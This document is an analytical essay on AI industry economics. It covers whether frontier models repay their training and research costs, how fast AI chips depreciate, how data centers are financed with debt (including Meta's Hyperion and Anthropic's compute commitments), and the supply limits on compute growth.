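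Even so, a successful model can easily repay the cost of its final training run, which produces the version customers use. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that such runs cost between $100 million and $1 billion. At the market growth in the middle two rows, a $1 billion run pays for itself if the version reaches annualized revenue of $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion within a month. Anthropic's total annualized revenue was about $81 billion in October, so a popular new Claude model would probably earn enough to repay its final run even if such runs now cost several times as much.

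### Whether research is a cost of each model

Suppose the version with $10 billion of annualized revenue leaves $3.2 billion to repay development, and its final run cost $1 billion. It has earned back 3.2 times that cost. If the laboratory also spent $9 billion on research (experiments and trial runs) that year and charges all of it to this version, the cost rises to $10 billion, and the version has earned back only about a third of it.

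A laboratory deciding whether to start a final run has good reason to leave out research, because it has already spent that money and can't get it back. It should compare only the cost of the run with the revenue the run will bring. An investor deciding whether to fund the laboratory has equally good reason to include research, because without more of it the laboratory would soon have nothing competitive to sell, so the investor will have to keep paying for it.

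Zhang and colleagues take a middle position. They treat development as producing both a model version, which loses about 96% of its value in a year, and a store of methods, data and infrastructure, which the developer carries into later models. They estimate that this store loses about 39% to 50% of its value a year, based on how fast rivals catch up after a developer takes the lead.

If the $9 billion of research loses 45% of its value in the first year, the laboratory should charge about $4 billion of it to that year's models. If it releases two equally successful models that year, each would account for $2 billion of research and $1 billion for its final run, and each would make a small profit. Later models would still have to earn back the other $5 billion, along with their share of any new research.

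Spreading research costs over several years helps most while spending is growing. If the laboratory keeps spending $9 billion a year, the charges from earlier years add up until the total is also $9 billion a year, the same as if it charged all research in the year it was done. Each of its two yearly releases then has to cover $4.5 billion of research plus $1 billion for its final run, and $3.2 billion is not enough.

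On this approach, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was covering its costs in 2025. Zhang and colleagues found that each company's revenue minus inference costs was less than the loss in value of its models and research, even before salaries and other expenses. This held for Anthropic however they divided development spending, and for OpenAI unless they left out the cost of serving free users. But when they assumed that models last as long as ordinary software, both companies appeared to have a surplus.

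Anthropic's 2026 results are less sensitive to this choice. Its operating result counts research spending as a cost when it occurs, which is the least favorable treatment for a company whose research budget is growing. On that basis, it lost about four cents per dollar of revenue in the first nine months, and it would have made a small profit without the third quarter's donation-matching charge. Anthropic's models as a group are therefore close to repaying all their costs, including research, while its revenue keeps growing quickly. OpenAI's published figures don't support a similar conclusion, though they aren't detailed enough to rule it out for some of its models.

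### What would settle the question

It would be most useful to know how each laboratory divides its compute between final training runs, research and serving customers, and how much revenue each model earns, but no developer publishes this. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 and will then have to publish full accounts, but judging by Anthropic's prospectus, even those may not show what each model costs and earns.

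Anthropic's results over the next few quarters will provide a partial test. The company expects to replace the compute it now rents at short notice with cheaper long-term capacity. If short-notice rentals were the main problem in the third quarter, compute costs should fall from 58 cents per dollar of revenue back toward 48 cents. If they stay near 58 cents or rise, then rising research costs or falling prices are probably offsetting the gains from growth.

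A laboratory that kept its research spending flat for a year would provide better evidence. If its customers stayed and its profits rose, that would support treating earlier losses as investment in a lasting business. Research would look more like a permanent running cost if customers left for newer models.

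## How long chips hold their value and who owes the debt

AI laboratories rent most of their chips, so if the chips lose value sooner than expected, the loss falls first on the buyers, more and more of whom have borrowed the money. *Tracking Trillions*, a study for Goldman Sachs (Lee and Greenbaum, 2026), identifies the useful life of chips as the most influential variable in the buildout's total cost.

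### Three lifetimes

A chip's physical life ends when it breaks, and its economic life ends when it earns less than it costs to run. Its accounting life is the number of years over which the owner chooses to spread its cost. People who argue about how long chips last often use evidence about one of these lifespans to settle a question about another.

A chip's physical life is probably the longest measure of its lifespan. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) notes that Google's cloud retired its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch, and that Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight. Chip failure was not the reason in either case. The failure rate of 9% a year that critics often quote counts interruptions to a Meta training run on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, including memory errors, most of which a restart fixes. At one research cluster, staff replaced only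 six of 1,056 chips, a rate of 0.36% a year for the A100 and 0.82% for the newer H100. Six replacements are too few for a precise estimate, but even at five times the H100 rate, more than three-quarters of the chips would still work after six years.

*The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025) puts the useful life of AI chips at only one to three years. Part of its evidence is a statement by an unnamed Google architect that chips under heavy load last three years at most. The dates when cloud companies retire their chips are hard to reconcile with that limit. The paper's argument about obsolescence is stronger. Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as the H100 from two years earlier, so by the paper's estimate an H100 costs about five times as much per token as a GB200.

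However, a chip that does a fifth of the work can still be rented out at a fifth of the price. Nvidia's B300, a close relative of the GB200, rented for $10.85 an hour in late November (EconoTimes, *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%*, 2026), and a fifth of that is $2.17. The H100 was renting for $2.74 an hour in mid-October (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). The two prices come from different measures, so the comparison is rough, but the H100 rents for at least as much as the critics' speed figures imply. If an H100 and its share of the server and cooling draw 1.4 kilowatts, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, its power costs 11 cents an hour. The H100 dates from 2022, and at a rent of $2.74 an hour it is still far from the end of its economic life.

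Companies typically depreciate servers over four to six years. For a while they only lengthened this period. Microsoft raised it from four years to six in 2022, and Alphabet did the same in 2023. But at the start of 2025, Amazon cut it from six years to five for some servers, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised its own to five and a half.

### What $100 billion of chips must earn

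The table shows what a company needs to earn from $100 billion of chips if they last three, five or six years and are worth nothing afterward. The last column assumes that half of each dollar customers pay for AI is left for the owner of the hardware, which is about what Anthropic's accounts imply. The company would need more revenue to cover buildings and power equipment.

| Working life | Depreciation per year | Cash needed per year for a 10% return | Customer revenue needed per year |
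|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $33.3 billion | $40.2 billion | $80 billion |
| 5 years | $20.0 billion | $26.4 billion | $53 billion |
| 6 years | $16.7 billion | $23.0 billion | $46 billion |

Most of the companies assume a useful life of five or six years. A five-year life requires about 15% more revenue than a six-year life, and a three-year life would require 75% more than a six-year life.

A company that depreciates its chips over six years when they last only three will have overstated its profits by $50 billion by the end of the third year, and must then write off that amount at once. Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accuses the big technology companies of something similar. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cites Burry's estimate that the largest of them will together understate depreciation by about $176 billion from 2026 to 2028, or roughly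 $59 billion a year. Alphabet alone made more than $59 billion in operating profit in half a year, so a correction on that scale would hurt these companies but wouldn't ruin them.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied in November that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal objects that the continued use of old chips doesn't prove that the accounts are right or that the investment earned enough. A chip can run for eight years without earning back its price if the rent is low.

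Zeoli thinks six years is about the right period for depreciating chips, but he criticizes charging the same amount every year, because chips earn most of their money early. A chip whose rent falls by a quarter each year earns 70% of its six-year revenue in the first three years, but the accounts charge only half its cost in that time. Hyperscalers bought most of their AI chips recently, so their profits would look better now than they will once the fleet is older.

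### What old chips rent for

In 2025 the evidence seemed to favor the critics. Rents for the H100 and the older A100 fell during the spring and summer before steadying, according to a16z's *Charts of the Week*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that most observers expected rents to fall much further as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, became widely available.

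During 2026 the price of a one-year H100 contract instead rose to 40% above its October 2025 low, SemiAnalysis found, and customers had booked in advance all the capacity due to open before August or September. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, has signed contracts running into 2029 for A100s, which date from 2020 (Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). At $2.74 an hour, an H100 in use 90% of the time brings in about $21,600 a year. If the chip and its share of the server cost $40,000, two years of rent would cover the purchase price, though not the running costs.

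These prices are less reliable than they look. In the week when transactions averaged $2.74, the median advertised price was $3.53, based on only 36 listings. The largest contracts are also private.

Resale prices would be a useful check, but few exist for large clusters. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that the loan agreements of CoreWeave and two similar companies, IREN and Nscale, don't let them sell their AI servers in the ordinary course of business. *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth* (McNulty, 2026) adds that a cluster's value depends on how well it runs and whether the team that knows its quirks is still there, neither of which a lender can easily see.

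CoreWeave reported in 2025 that H100 customers were renewing at prices only 5% lower than before, which is good evidence that the chips have a long economic life if the two sides bargained freely. But Cape Fear Advisors recommends checking who the customer is. Microsoft supplied 67% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025 and also competes with it.

Lee and Greenbaum think that current rents imply useful lives of five to six years or more for chips, but they can't tell whether this reflects lasting value or an extreme shortage. Some of the reasons old chips hold their value would outlast a shortage. Many older data centers supply only 5 to 10 kilowatts to each rack, and a rack of new chips needs more than 100, so removing the old chips wouldn't make room for new ones. Cheap open-weight models also create demand for older chips, which helps the chips' owners even as the models take revenue from the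 laboratories. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* estimates that a company can run such models on rented chips for 12 to 35 cents per million output tokens if it keeps the chips in full use. Ornn sells data on chip prices, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but the logic is sound.

### What a glut would do

Suppose an H100 costs 80 cents an hour to run, including staff and space. If it rents for $2.74 an hour, its owner keeps $1.94. If new data centers open faster than demand grows and the rent halves, the owner keeps 57 cents, 71% less. Owners will still rent out their chips, because switching them off makes sense only when the rent drops below 80 cents. So little capacity leaves the market, and rents stay low.

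Older chips would be affected most because running costs take a larger share of their rent. They would also lose the customers who rent them only because nothing better is available. SemiAnalysis reports that Blackwell chips now generate 30 times as many tokens per second on frontier workloads as the previous generation did a year earlier. To match the rent per token of a $10.85 B300, an H100 would have to rent for 36 cents, well below its running cost in this example. H100s rent for much more than that partly because much of their work is less demanding, and partly because Blackwells are scarce.

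So the rental evidence counts strongly against the claim that chips wear out or stop being worth running after three years in today's market. It is much weaker evidence about chips bought in 2026, because far more capacity will probably be running when they are three years old in 2029.

### From cash to debt

Hyperscalers used to owe less than most other firms, but they now spend more than their operations bring in. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion hyperscalers need for extra compute from 2025 to 2028.

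Some of this debt is ordinary bonds, which the whole company must repay. In other cases, a developer borrows to build the data center and the hyperscaler promises to pay rent under a lease. The ratings company Moody's counted about $970 billion of hyperscalers' lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. Another source is private credit, which is loans that investment funds negotiate directly with borrowers. Morgan Stanley expects it to supply about $800 billion, or 70% of the debt.

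Many of these loans go to a special-purpose company, which exists only to own assets and owe the debt on them. If it fails, its lenders can take the assets but usually can't demand repayment from the technology company that uses them, unless that company has given a guarantee. Special-purpose companies can borrow 70% to 80% of what a site costs, a far larger share than a hyperscaler would borrow against its whole business.

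### Meta's Hyperion deal

Meta's Hyperion data center, at about two gigawatts, costs around $30 billion. That is about $15 million per megawatt, roughly the price of the building and its power supply, so Meta will presumably buy most of the chips separately.

According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta owned the whole project before selling 80% of it to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Debt therefore covers about 90% of the cost, and a fall of just over 10% in the site's value would wipe out the owners' stake.

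Lenders accepted this because of Meta's promises. Meta is the only tenant and has agreed to five four-year leases, running from 2029 to 2049, when the debt falls due. It can leave part or all of the site at the end of any lease. If it does, Beignet sells what Meta leaves, and Meta pays the difference if the price is below a guaranteed minimum. According to MBI Deep Dives' *The coming debt deluge?*, the guarantee covers the first 16 years. Meta also carries much of the construction risk. An investor writing as findvalue23 reports in *Study* that Meta must pay rent even if the building is late, in exchange for later credits, and must cover costs beyond 105% of the budget.

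Under American accounting rules, Meta doesn't have to report either the later leases or the guarantee as debt, even though it will end up paying one or the other. Investors who look only at its balance sheet will therefore think it owes less than it does. Beignet's debt carries interest of 6.58%, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably pay on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that this will cost Meta more than $5 billion extra over the life of the debt. He thinks Meta accepts the cost because shareholders value the company more highly when it looks like a software business than a builder of infrastructure.

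Hyperion's lenders rely mainly on Meta's credit, and Meta is very profitable. Deals with weaker tenants are riskier. In June 2025 xAI borrowed $5 billion on terms that let the lenders take over its Colossus cluster of 200,000 chips and rent it out until they recover their money. At the current H100 rent, a cluster of that size could bring in over $4 billion a year before running costs. But the lenders would most likely take it over during a glut, when the rent would be much lower.

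### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the money for compute comes from the companies that sell it. In November 2025, Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services (Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*). These investments could cover at most half of that purchase. Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic from 2023 to 2025. It has also given Anthropic a line of credit that becomes available in stages as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

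A supplier can also guarantee a customer's debt. Broadcom supplies the TPU chips that Anthropic leases, and it guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion that the chips' owner borrowed to buy them. Lenders rely on Broadcom's credit rating because Anthropic has had none. Forkast reports plans for a second, similar deal of about $36 billion.

It can be sensible for a supplier to lend to a customer or guarantee its debt, because the supplier knows the customer's business well and may judge its prospects better than a bank. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses money on the loan or guarantee as well as future sales. In the late 1990s, makers of telecommunications equipment lent customers billions of dollars to buy their products. When the customers failed, the loans went bad, and much of the demand turned out to have existed only because of the lending.

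### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $475 billion to $901 billion, mainly because they count different things. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) repeats Reuters' account of a September draft of the prospectus. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026) use the November versions.

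| Total | Reported by | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Dina, September | Expected spending with six partners over a decade, including chip leases |
| At least $475 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud purchases only |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, October | Cloud purchases and chip leases |
| About $800 billion | Parekh, October | Commitments added up by partner |
| $895.4 billion | Sean, November 2 | All compute and infrastructure commitments |
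| $900.9 billion | EconoTimes, November 10 | All purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, through 2045 |

Even the largest total is incomplete, because it is based on a table that omits a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity that Anthropic expects to take from Google between 2028 and 2031.

According to the September draft, Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the $518 billion (about $414 billion) or had to pay it regardless of use. Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft in the draft, plus $161.2 billion of chip leases tied to Broadcom, add up to almost exactly this amount, so they are probably the commitments it can't exit. It can exit most of its agreements with xAI, which are worth up to $84.5 billion.

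By November the minimum payments to the three cloud companies had risen to $276.2 billion: $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. With the chip leases, that makes about $437 billion of firm commitments, or just under half of the $900.9 billion. Some of the rest may be equally firm, but nobody has published a full breakdown. The contracts also include a few ways out, such as Anthropic's right to cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

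As of June, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for about $10.8 billion of future service, far less than the $70.7 billion of Anthropic's own commitments that fall due in the year from October 2026. The company is offering discounts to customers who accept minimum payments over several years. Amodei said in December 2025 that he plans capacity around a demand scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning he expects demand to be higher about nine times in ten.

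### How a shock would spread

If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of about $68 billion a year and it could cancel none of its commitments, it would be short by about $25 billion in the first year and $71 billion a year after that. Its commitments come to $70.7 billion in the first year and then average about $117 billion a year through 2030, and its other cash costs are roughly $22 billion a year. The $146.7 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the end of September would cover the shortfall until about the middle of 2029, and longer with the money from its November share sale.

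Anthropic's shareholders would lose first, long before 2029, because the share price would fall as soon as investors saw the problem. Anthropic would then drop whatever it could, starting with compute rented at short notice. That would lower short-term rents and hurt the owners of older chips that aren't rented out on long contracts. Google and Amazon would still collect their minimum payments, but their shares in Anthropic would be worth less.

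If Anthropic eventually couldn't pay, the hyperscalers would lose the rent while still owing interest and lease payments. Van Nieuwerburgh expects a hyperscaler in this position to move work from leased buildings into ones it owns, which passes the loss to developers as the leases end. The developers lose their own money first, then guarantors such as Broadcom or Meta have to pay, and lenders lose only what the guarantees don't cover.

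Late payment can do damage faster than slow growth can. A special-purpose company often has one tenant and little spare cash. If the tenant pays a quarter's rent three months late, the company may miss a debt payment unless it has a reserve or a guarantor.

New construction would probably slow before any lender lost money, because lenders act on what they expect. Powerloom's *The First Fissures* reports that Blue Owl has had trouble finding lenders for one AI project and that banks struggled to place $38 billion of debt for an Oracle campus at the price they wanted. A hyperscaler can finish the buildings it has started and delay buying chips, so a slowdown would hurt chip makers early. An analyst interviewed by PREA Quarterly (2026) is less worried about refinancing than he was, because he thinks large bond sales such as Hyperion's have pushed back the date when many loans come due at once.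 He still worries about the small number of tenants.

Lee and Greenbaum describe how trouble could start without any fall in demand. If power or equipment shortages delay enough projects, investors begin to doubt that the revenue will arrive in time, and companies then postpone other projects. In May they thought the industry had not reached that point, but that "the buffer is not wide". Microsoft's $5 billion cut to its 2026 spending forecast is a small example of such delays, since it came from rented capacity arriving late. The forecasts for 2027 will show whether companies have begun to postpone other projects in response.

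Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) give a calmer assessment in *Financing the AI boom*, published in January 2026 by the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. They judge the risks to the economy and the financial system to be moderate. Private credit funds had lent AI-related companies more than $200 billion, but these loans made up only about 5% of the average fund's lending. American investment in data centers and chip factories was about 1% of GDP, half the size of the rise in technology investment during the dot-com boom. Japan's property boom in the 1980s was more than five times as large.

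Aldasoro and colleagues still see reasons for concern. Private lenders charged AI companies about 6.2 percentage points over a benchmark rate, almost the same as the 6.1 points they charged other borrowers, but stock investors were pricing AI companies for exceptional growth. The researchers conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are expecting too much. After earlier investment booms ended, GDP growth slowed by more than one percentage point on average. The slowdown was worst after the dot-com boom, even though that boom was fairly small.

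Their comparison with past booms is already out of date because it uses figures from 2025, and the five largest hyperscalers have since roughly doubled their yearly spending. Investors seem to regard data centers as riskier than they used to. Van Nieuwerburgh finds that shares in data center landlords once moved about half as much as the stock market but now move about as much, so they would offer little protection if technology shares fell.

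## How fast computing capacity can grow

Companies can turn money into compute only as fast as factories make chips and data centers get power to run them. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the compute in newly sold AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In 2023, when buyers rushed to get Nvidia's new H100 after ChatGPT's release, it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had no sales by July 2026.

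That rate is for new chips. The total stock has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. Because chips differ in speed, Epoch counts them in H100 equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same compute. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, so they sold about 13 million in 2025. If sales grow 2.5-fold in 2026, to 33 million, the stock will grow 2.7-fold, to 53 million. The same sales growth in 2027 would increase the stock 2.6-fold. The stock's growth is therefore likely to slow a little even if sales keep growing at the same rate.

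### Why agent capacity grew faster than compute

The number of AI agents that the world's chips can run grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while the chips' compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agent is a model that works through a long task largely by itself. Compute is a measure of arithmetic operations, but running an agent also depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data.

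A model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must read the model's parameters from memory, along with stored data about all the text so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through the parameters takes about 0.9 milliseconds. Hundreds of users can share that pass, but the chips must read each user's stored data separately. While the model is writing, reading from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

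Agents often work with very long texts, such as large codebases, which adds to what the chips must read. By the same estimate, the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second if each request came with 8,000 tokens of input. With 16 times as much input, or 128,000 tokens, they could generate only 500 million tokens a second, one-fortieth as many.

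Faster memory and better links between chips therefore let a chip run more agents even if its arithmetic is no faster, and both have improved greatly in recent chips. Mujtaba reports in *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* that the GB300 is about 20 times as fast at agent work as Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Over the year, buyers added 1.6 times the compute they already had and 3.6 times the agent capacity, so the new chips can run 2.25 times as many agents per unit of compute as the older ones.

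Agents now account for most of the traffic on chips that serve customers, according to Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) of SemiAnalysis, so the 4.6-fold figure is probably the better guide to how much AI companies can sell. But part of the increase comes from newer chips becoming a larger share of the stock. Once they make up most of the stock, agent capacity can outgrow compute only if the next generation brings another large gain in memory and links.

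### Chip factories and packaging

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. A shortage of logic dies, memory or packaging holds up the whole chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that all three have been in tight supply since 2023, though the worst shortage has moved from one to another.

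Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has since expanded its packaging lines. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that the shortfall will narrow from about 20% in early 2026 to about 10% by the end of the year.

In 2025, logic production looked like less of a constraint than packaging or memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. They could get more logic dies by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. The AI boom also began by drawing on capacity built for other products. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that before ChatGPT, factories already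 made nearly 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch some of that capacity to AI.

AI companies now have less advanced chipmaking capacity left to take over from other customers. *AI芯片荒蔓延，或成中美科技角力最大变量* (2026), a Chinese-language article on Huxiu, reports that TSMC's 3-nanometer lines are running above their rated capacity, that customers have reserved all its 2-nanometer capacity until 2028, and that even Apple is short of chips. If AI companies' share of advanced logic doubled every year from 12% in 2025, it would reach 96% in 2028. After that, AI chip production could grow only as fast as factories or chip designs improved.

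TSMC plans to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, but the new capacity will take years to arrive. Epoch AI estimates that upgrading an existing factory takes about two years, partly because the machines take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new factory takes four to five years, including permits. According to the Huxiu article, TSMC also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, because chip makers remember expanding for demand that then disappeared.

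### Memory

Memory is now the tightest of the three. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, treat it as the limit on how much AI hardware the world can make through 2027. Factories make chips on silicon discs called wafers, and one wafer of high-bandwidth memory takes as much factory capacity as three wafers of ordinary server memory, according to Creative Strategies' *Masters of the Supply Chain*. Making more memory for AI therefore leaves much less for other buyers.

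The memory shortage also affects other industries. Some memory prices rose more than 600% in 2025, and the Huxiu article cites forecasts that the shortage will shrink the personal computer market by 11% and the smartphone market by 13% in 2026. Epoch AI found that memory's share of AI chips' component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. At that share, if the price of memory doubles, a fixed budget for components buys 39% fewer chips. Some of the growth in capital expenditure may therefore be covering higher prices instead of buying more compute.

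SK Hynix, one of the main suppliers, thinks the memory shortage could last until 2030. Memory makers cut investment in 2023 and 2024 after a slump, and they have reason to be careful now. In *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, Howell (2026) sees a risk that the shortage will end in overcapacity.

### Power, construction and permits

AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A large site can't open until the local grid can supply it, and that may require new power lines, substations or even a power plant. In October 2025 Satya Nadella said Microsoft might have chips "sitting in inventory" because it had no powered buildings to put them in. According to the Huxiu article, power was the main limit in 2024 and 2025, but chip production became the main limit in 2026. Power may still be scarce, but a company that can't get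 enough chips may not notice that it lacks the power to run more of them.

Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years to build, which is at the fast end of the two to six years that big American plants have taken in the past. Permits can add to this. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch expects them to matter less in the current political climate, and a company can apply before it has raised the money. Residents can also delay a project by fighting its zoning approval. If they win, the builder can go elsewhere but may have to wait for a new grid connection. Losing a site delays only that project, unlike a memory shortage, which affects nearly all of them.

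Data center buildings usually take one to two years to construct. xAI finished the first phase of its Colossus site in 122 days, while Meta's much larger Hyperion may take four to five years. Despite these construction times, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is 3.3-fold growth a year, faster than the growth in chip sales.

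Even short delays keep a lot of compute out of use, because most AI chips were sold recently. Of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running by then if installation takes three months, but only about 12 million if it takes six. Late deliveries held down Microsoft's spending in 2026, which suggests that such delays still matter.

### Signs of shortage

Companies selling AI were already rationing it in early 2026. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here* reports that weekly token use on OpenRouter quadrupled between January and March. Anthropic changed its terms to discourage heavy use at peak hours, and Amazon said "capacity constraints" had limited its growth. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked compute.

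Rationing can also mean a price is too low. A customer on a flat monthly subscription pays nothing extra for heavy use, so a laboratory might limit usage even if it could easily rent more chips. The roughly 30% rise in chip rents between January and May is stronger evidence of a shortage, because it shows that buyers competed for the same machines.

The shortage may get worse. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of a given size grows about 3.4-fold a year, while token use has been growing about tenfold a year. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because many of the extra tokens may come from small models and any given ability keeps getting cheaper to run. If demand outgrows supply, the price of the largest models should rise, and everyday users will move to smaller ones.

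### Why bigger steps take longer

The time from planning an AI project to putting the resulting model into use is its lead time. Epoch AI argued in the second half of 2025 that lead times grow as laboratories buy more compute, because each new scale requires something slower to build:

| What the laboratory needs | Its investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
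| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | Half a year |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| An upgraded chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On this estimate, each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. If a company finishes each tenfold step before starting the next, its compute grows tenfold a year when each step takes one year, 3.2-fold a year when it takes two, and 2.2-fold a year when it takes three.

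Uncertain returns give companies a good reason not to order everything at once, even though doing so would avoid the wait. Suppose a $100 billion project has a 40% chance of earning $200 billion and otherwise earns nothing. On average it loses $20 billion. If the company can spend the first $10 billion, see how customers respond and then decide about the other $90 billion, it makes an average profit of $34 billion. But waiting for results slows growth, and longer lead times make the wait longer. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's stock of compute, then worth over $15 billion, would reach $1 trillion around 2030 if it kept growing 2.2-fold a year, but only around 2035 with longer lead times.

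The leading laboratories haven't slowed down in this way so far. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, and Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic has signed about $900 billion of commitments without waiting for results. Investors can also learn from sales growth within months, long before a new data center opens.

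The argument fits the chip and memory makers better. Their factories take the longest to build, and they held back in 2023 and 2024 until they had seen more demand. However quickly the laboratories sign contracts, they will eventually have to wait for those factories.

### How much of the world's compute the laboratories use

For now, the laboratories can grow faster than the chip industry by taking over compute that others use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, Anthropic at least a million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Together the three had 20% to 30% of the compute in operation. The laboratories inside Google and Meta add perhaps 15%, so the five laboratories with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total.

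These are shares of use, not ownership. Five hyperscalers owned about 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it out and use some for other purposes, such as recommending Instagram posts. Smaller developers, open-weight models and research in fields like biology use part of the rest. The estimates are rough, especially for Google and Meta. Google says about half of its AI compute goes to its cloud business, but it is unclear how much either company's laboratory uses.

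OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. If their share is *s*, their compute grows *a*-fold a year and the world's grows *b*-fold, their share after *t* years is *s* × (*a*/*b*)^*t*. Starting from 20%, it rises as follows:

| Growth of the two laboratories | Growth of the world total | Years to reach 40% | Years to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold a year | 3-fold a year | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 4-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 2.9 |
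| 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 3.8 | 7.6 |

The first row is Epoch AI's illustration. The second may be closer to what will happen, since growth in the world's stock of compute is heading toward 2.5-fold. In that scenario, the two companies would hold 80% of the world's compute around the end of 2028. Their growth would probably slow before then, because Google, Meta and others want to keep a good part of it. If the two companies' share were capped at 60%, they would reach that limit in only 2.3 years.

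Once the laboratories' share of total computing capacity stops rising, their capacity can grow only as fast as the total. For the total to keep growing fourfold a year, chip makers would have to sell four times as much compute each year as the year before. Epoch AI says that AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective a year, so capital expenditure would have to roughly triple annually. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to more than $9 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of current annual world output. Even if cost-effectiveness improved by 60% a year, spending would reach nearly $16 trillion in 2030. This is why Epoch thinks AI would have to transform the economy before such growth could happen.

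If companies' annual spending reached its ceiling and stayed there, computing capacity would still grow for at least some years, because they would add new and better chips faster than old ones wore out.

### Whether money or supply sets the limit

Some analysts think the laboratories will run out of money before they run out of chips. The largest hyperscalers now depend on lenders for further growth. Rising rents don't settle the matter, because rents would also rise if customers wanted more compute and nobody could borrow enough to buy the chips. It is more useful to look at whether the chip makers have anything left to sell:

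| What limits growth | Chip rents | Chip and memory makers | Lenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical supply | Rising | Sell all they can make | Fund most sound projects |
| Money | Rising | Have spare capacity | Turn down sound projects |
| Demand | Falling | Have spare capacity | Pull back as rents fall |

Most of the evidence from 2026 fits the first row. TSMC's most advanced lines are full, memory makers can't meet demand, and the hyperscalers have mostly raised their spending plans. Nvidia's data center revenue still rose 117% in a year (Kelly 2026, *‘Now, compute is revenue’*), so the shortages have slowed growth but not stopped it. Money is already the tighter limit for some borrowers, such as developers that have struggled to find lenders for projects with weaker tenants.

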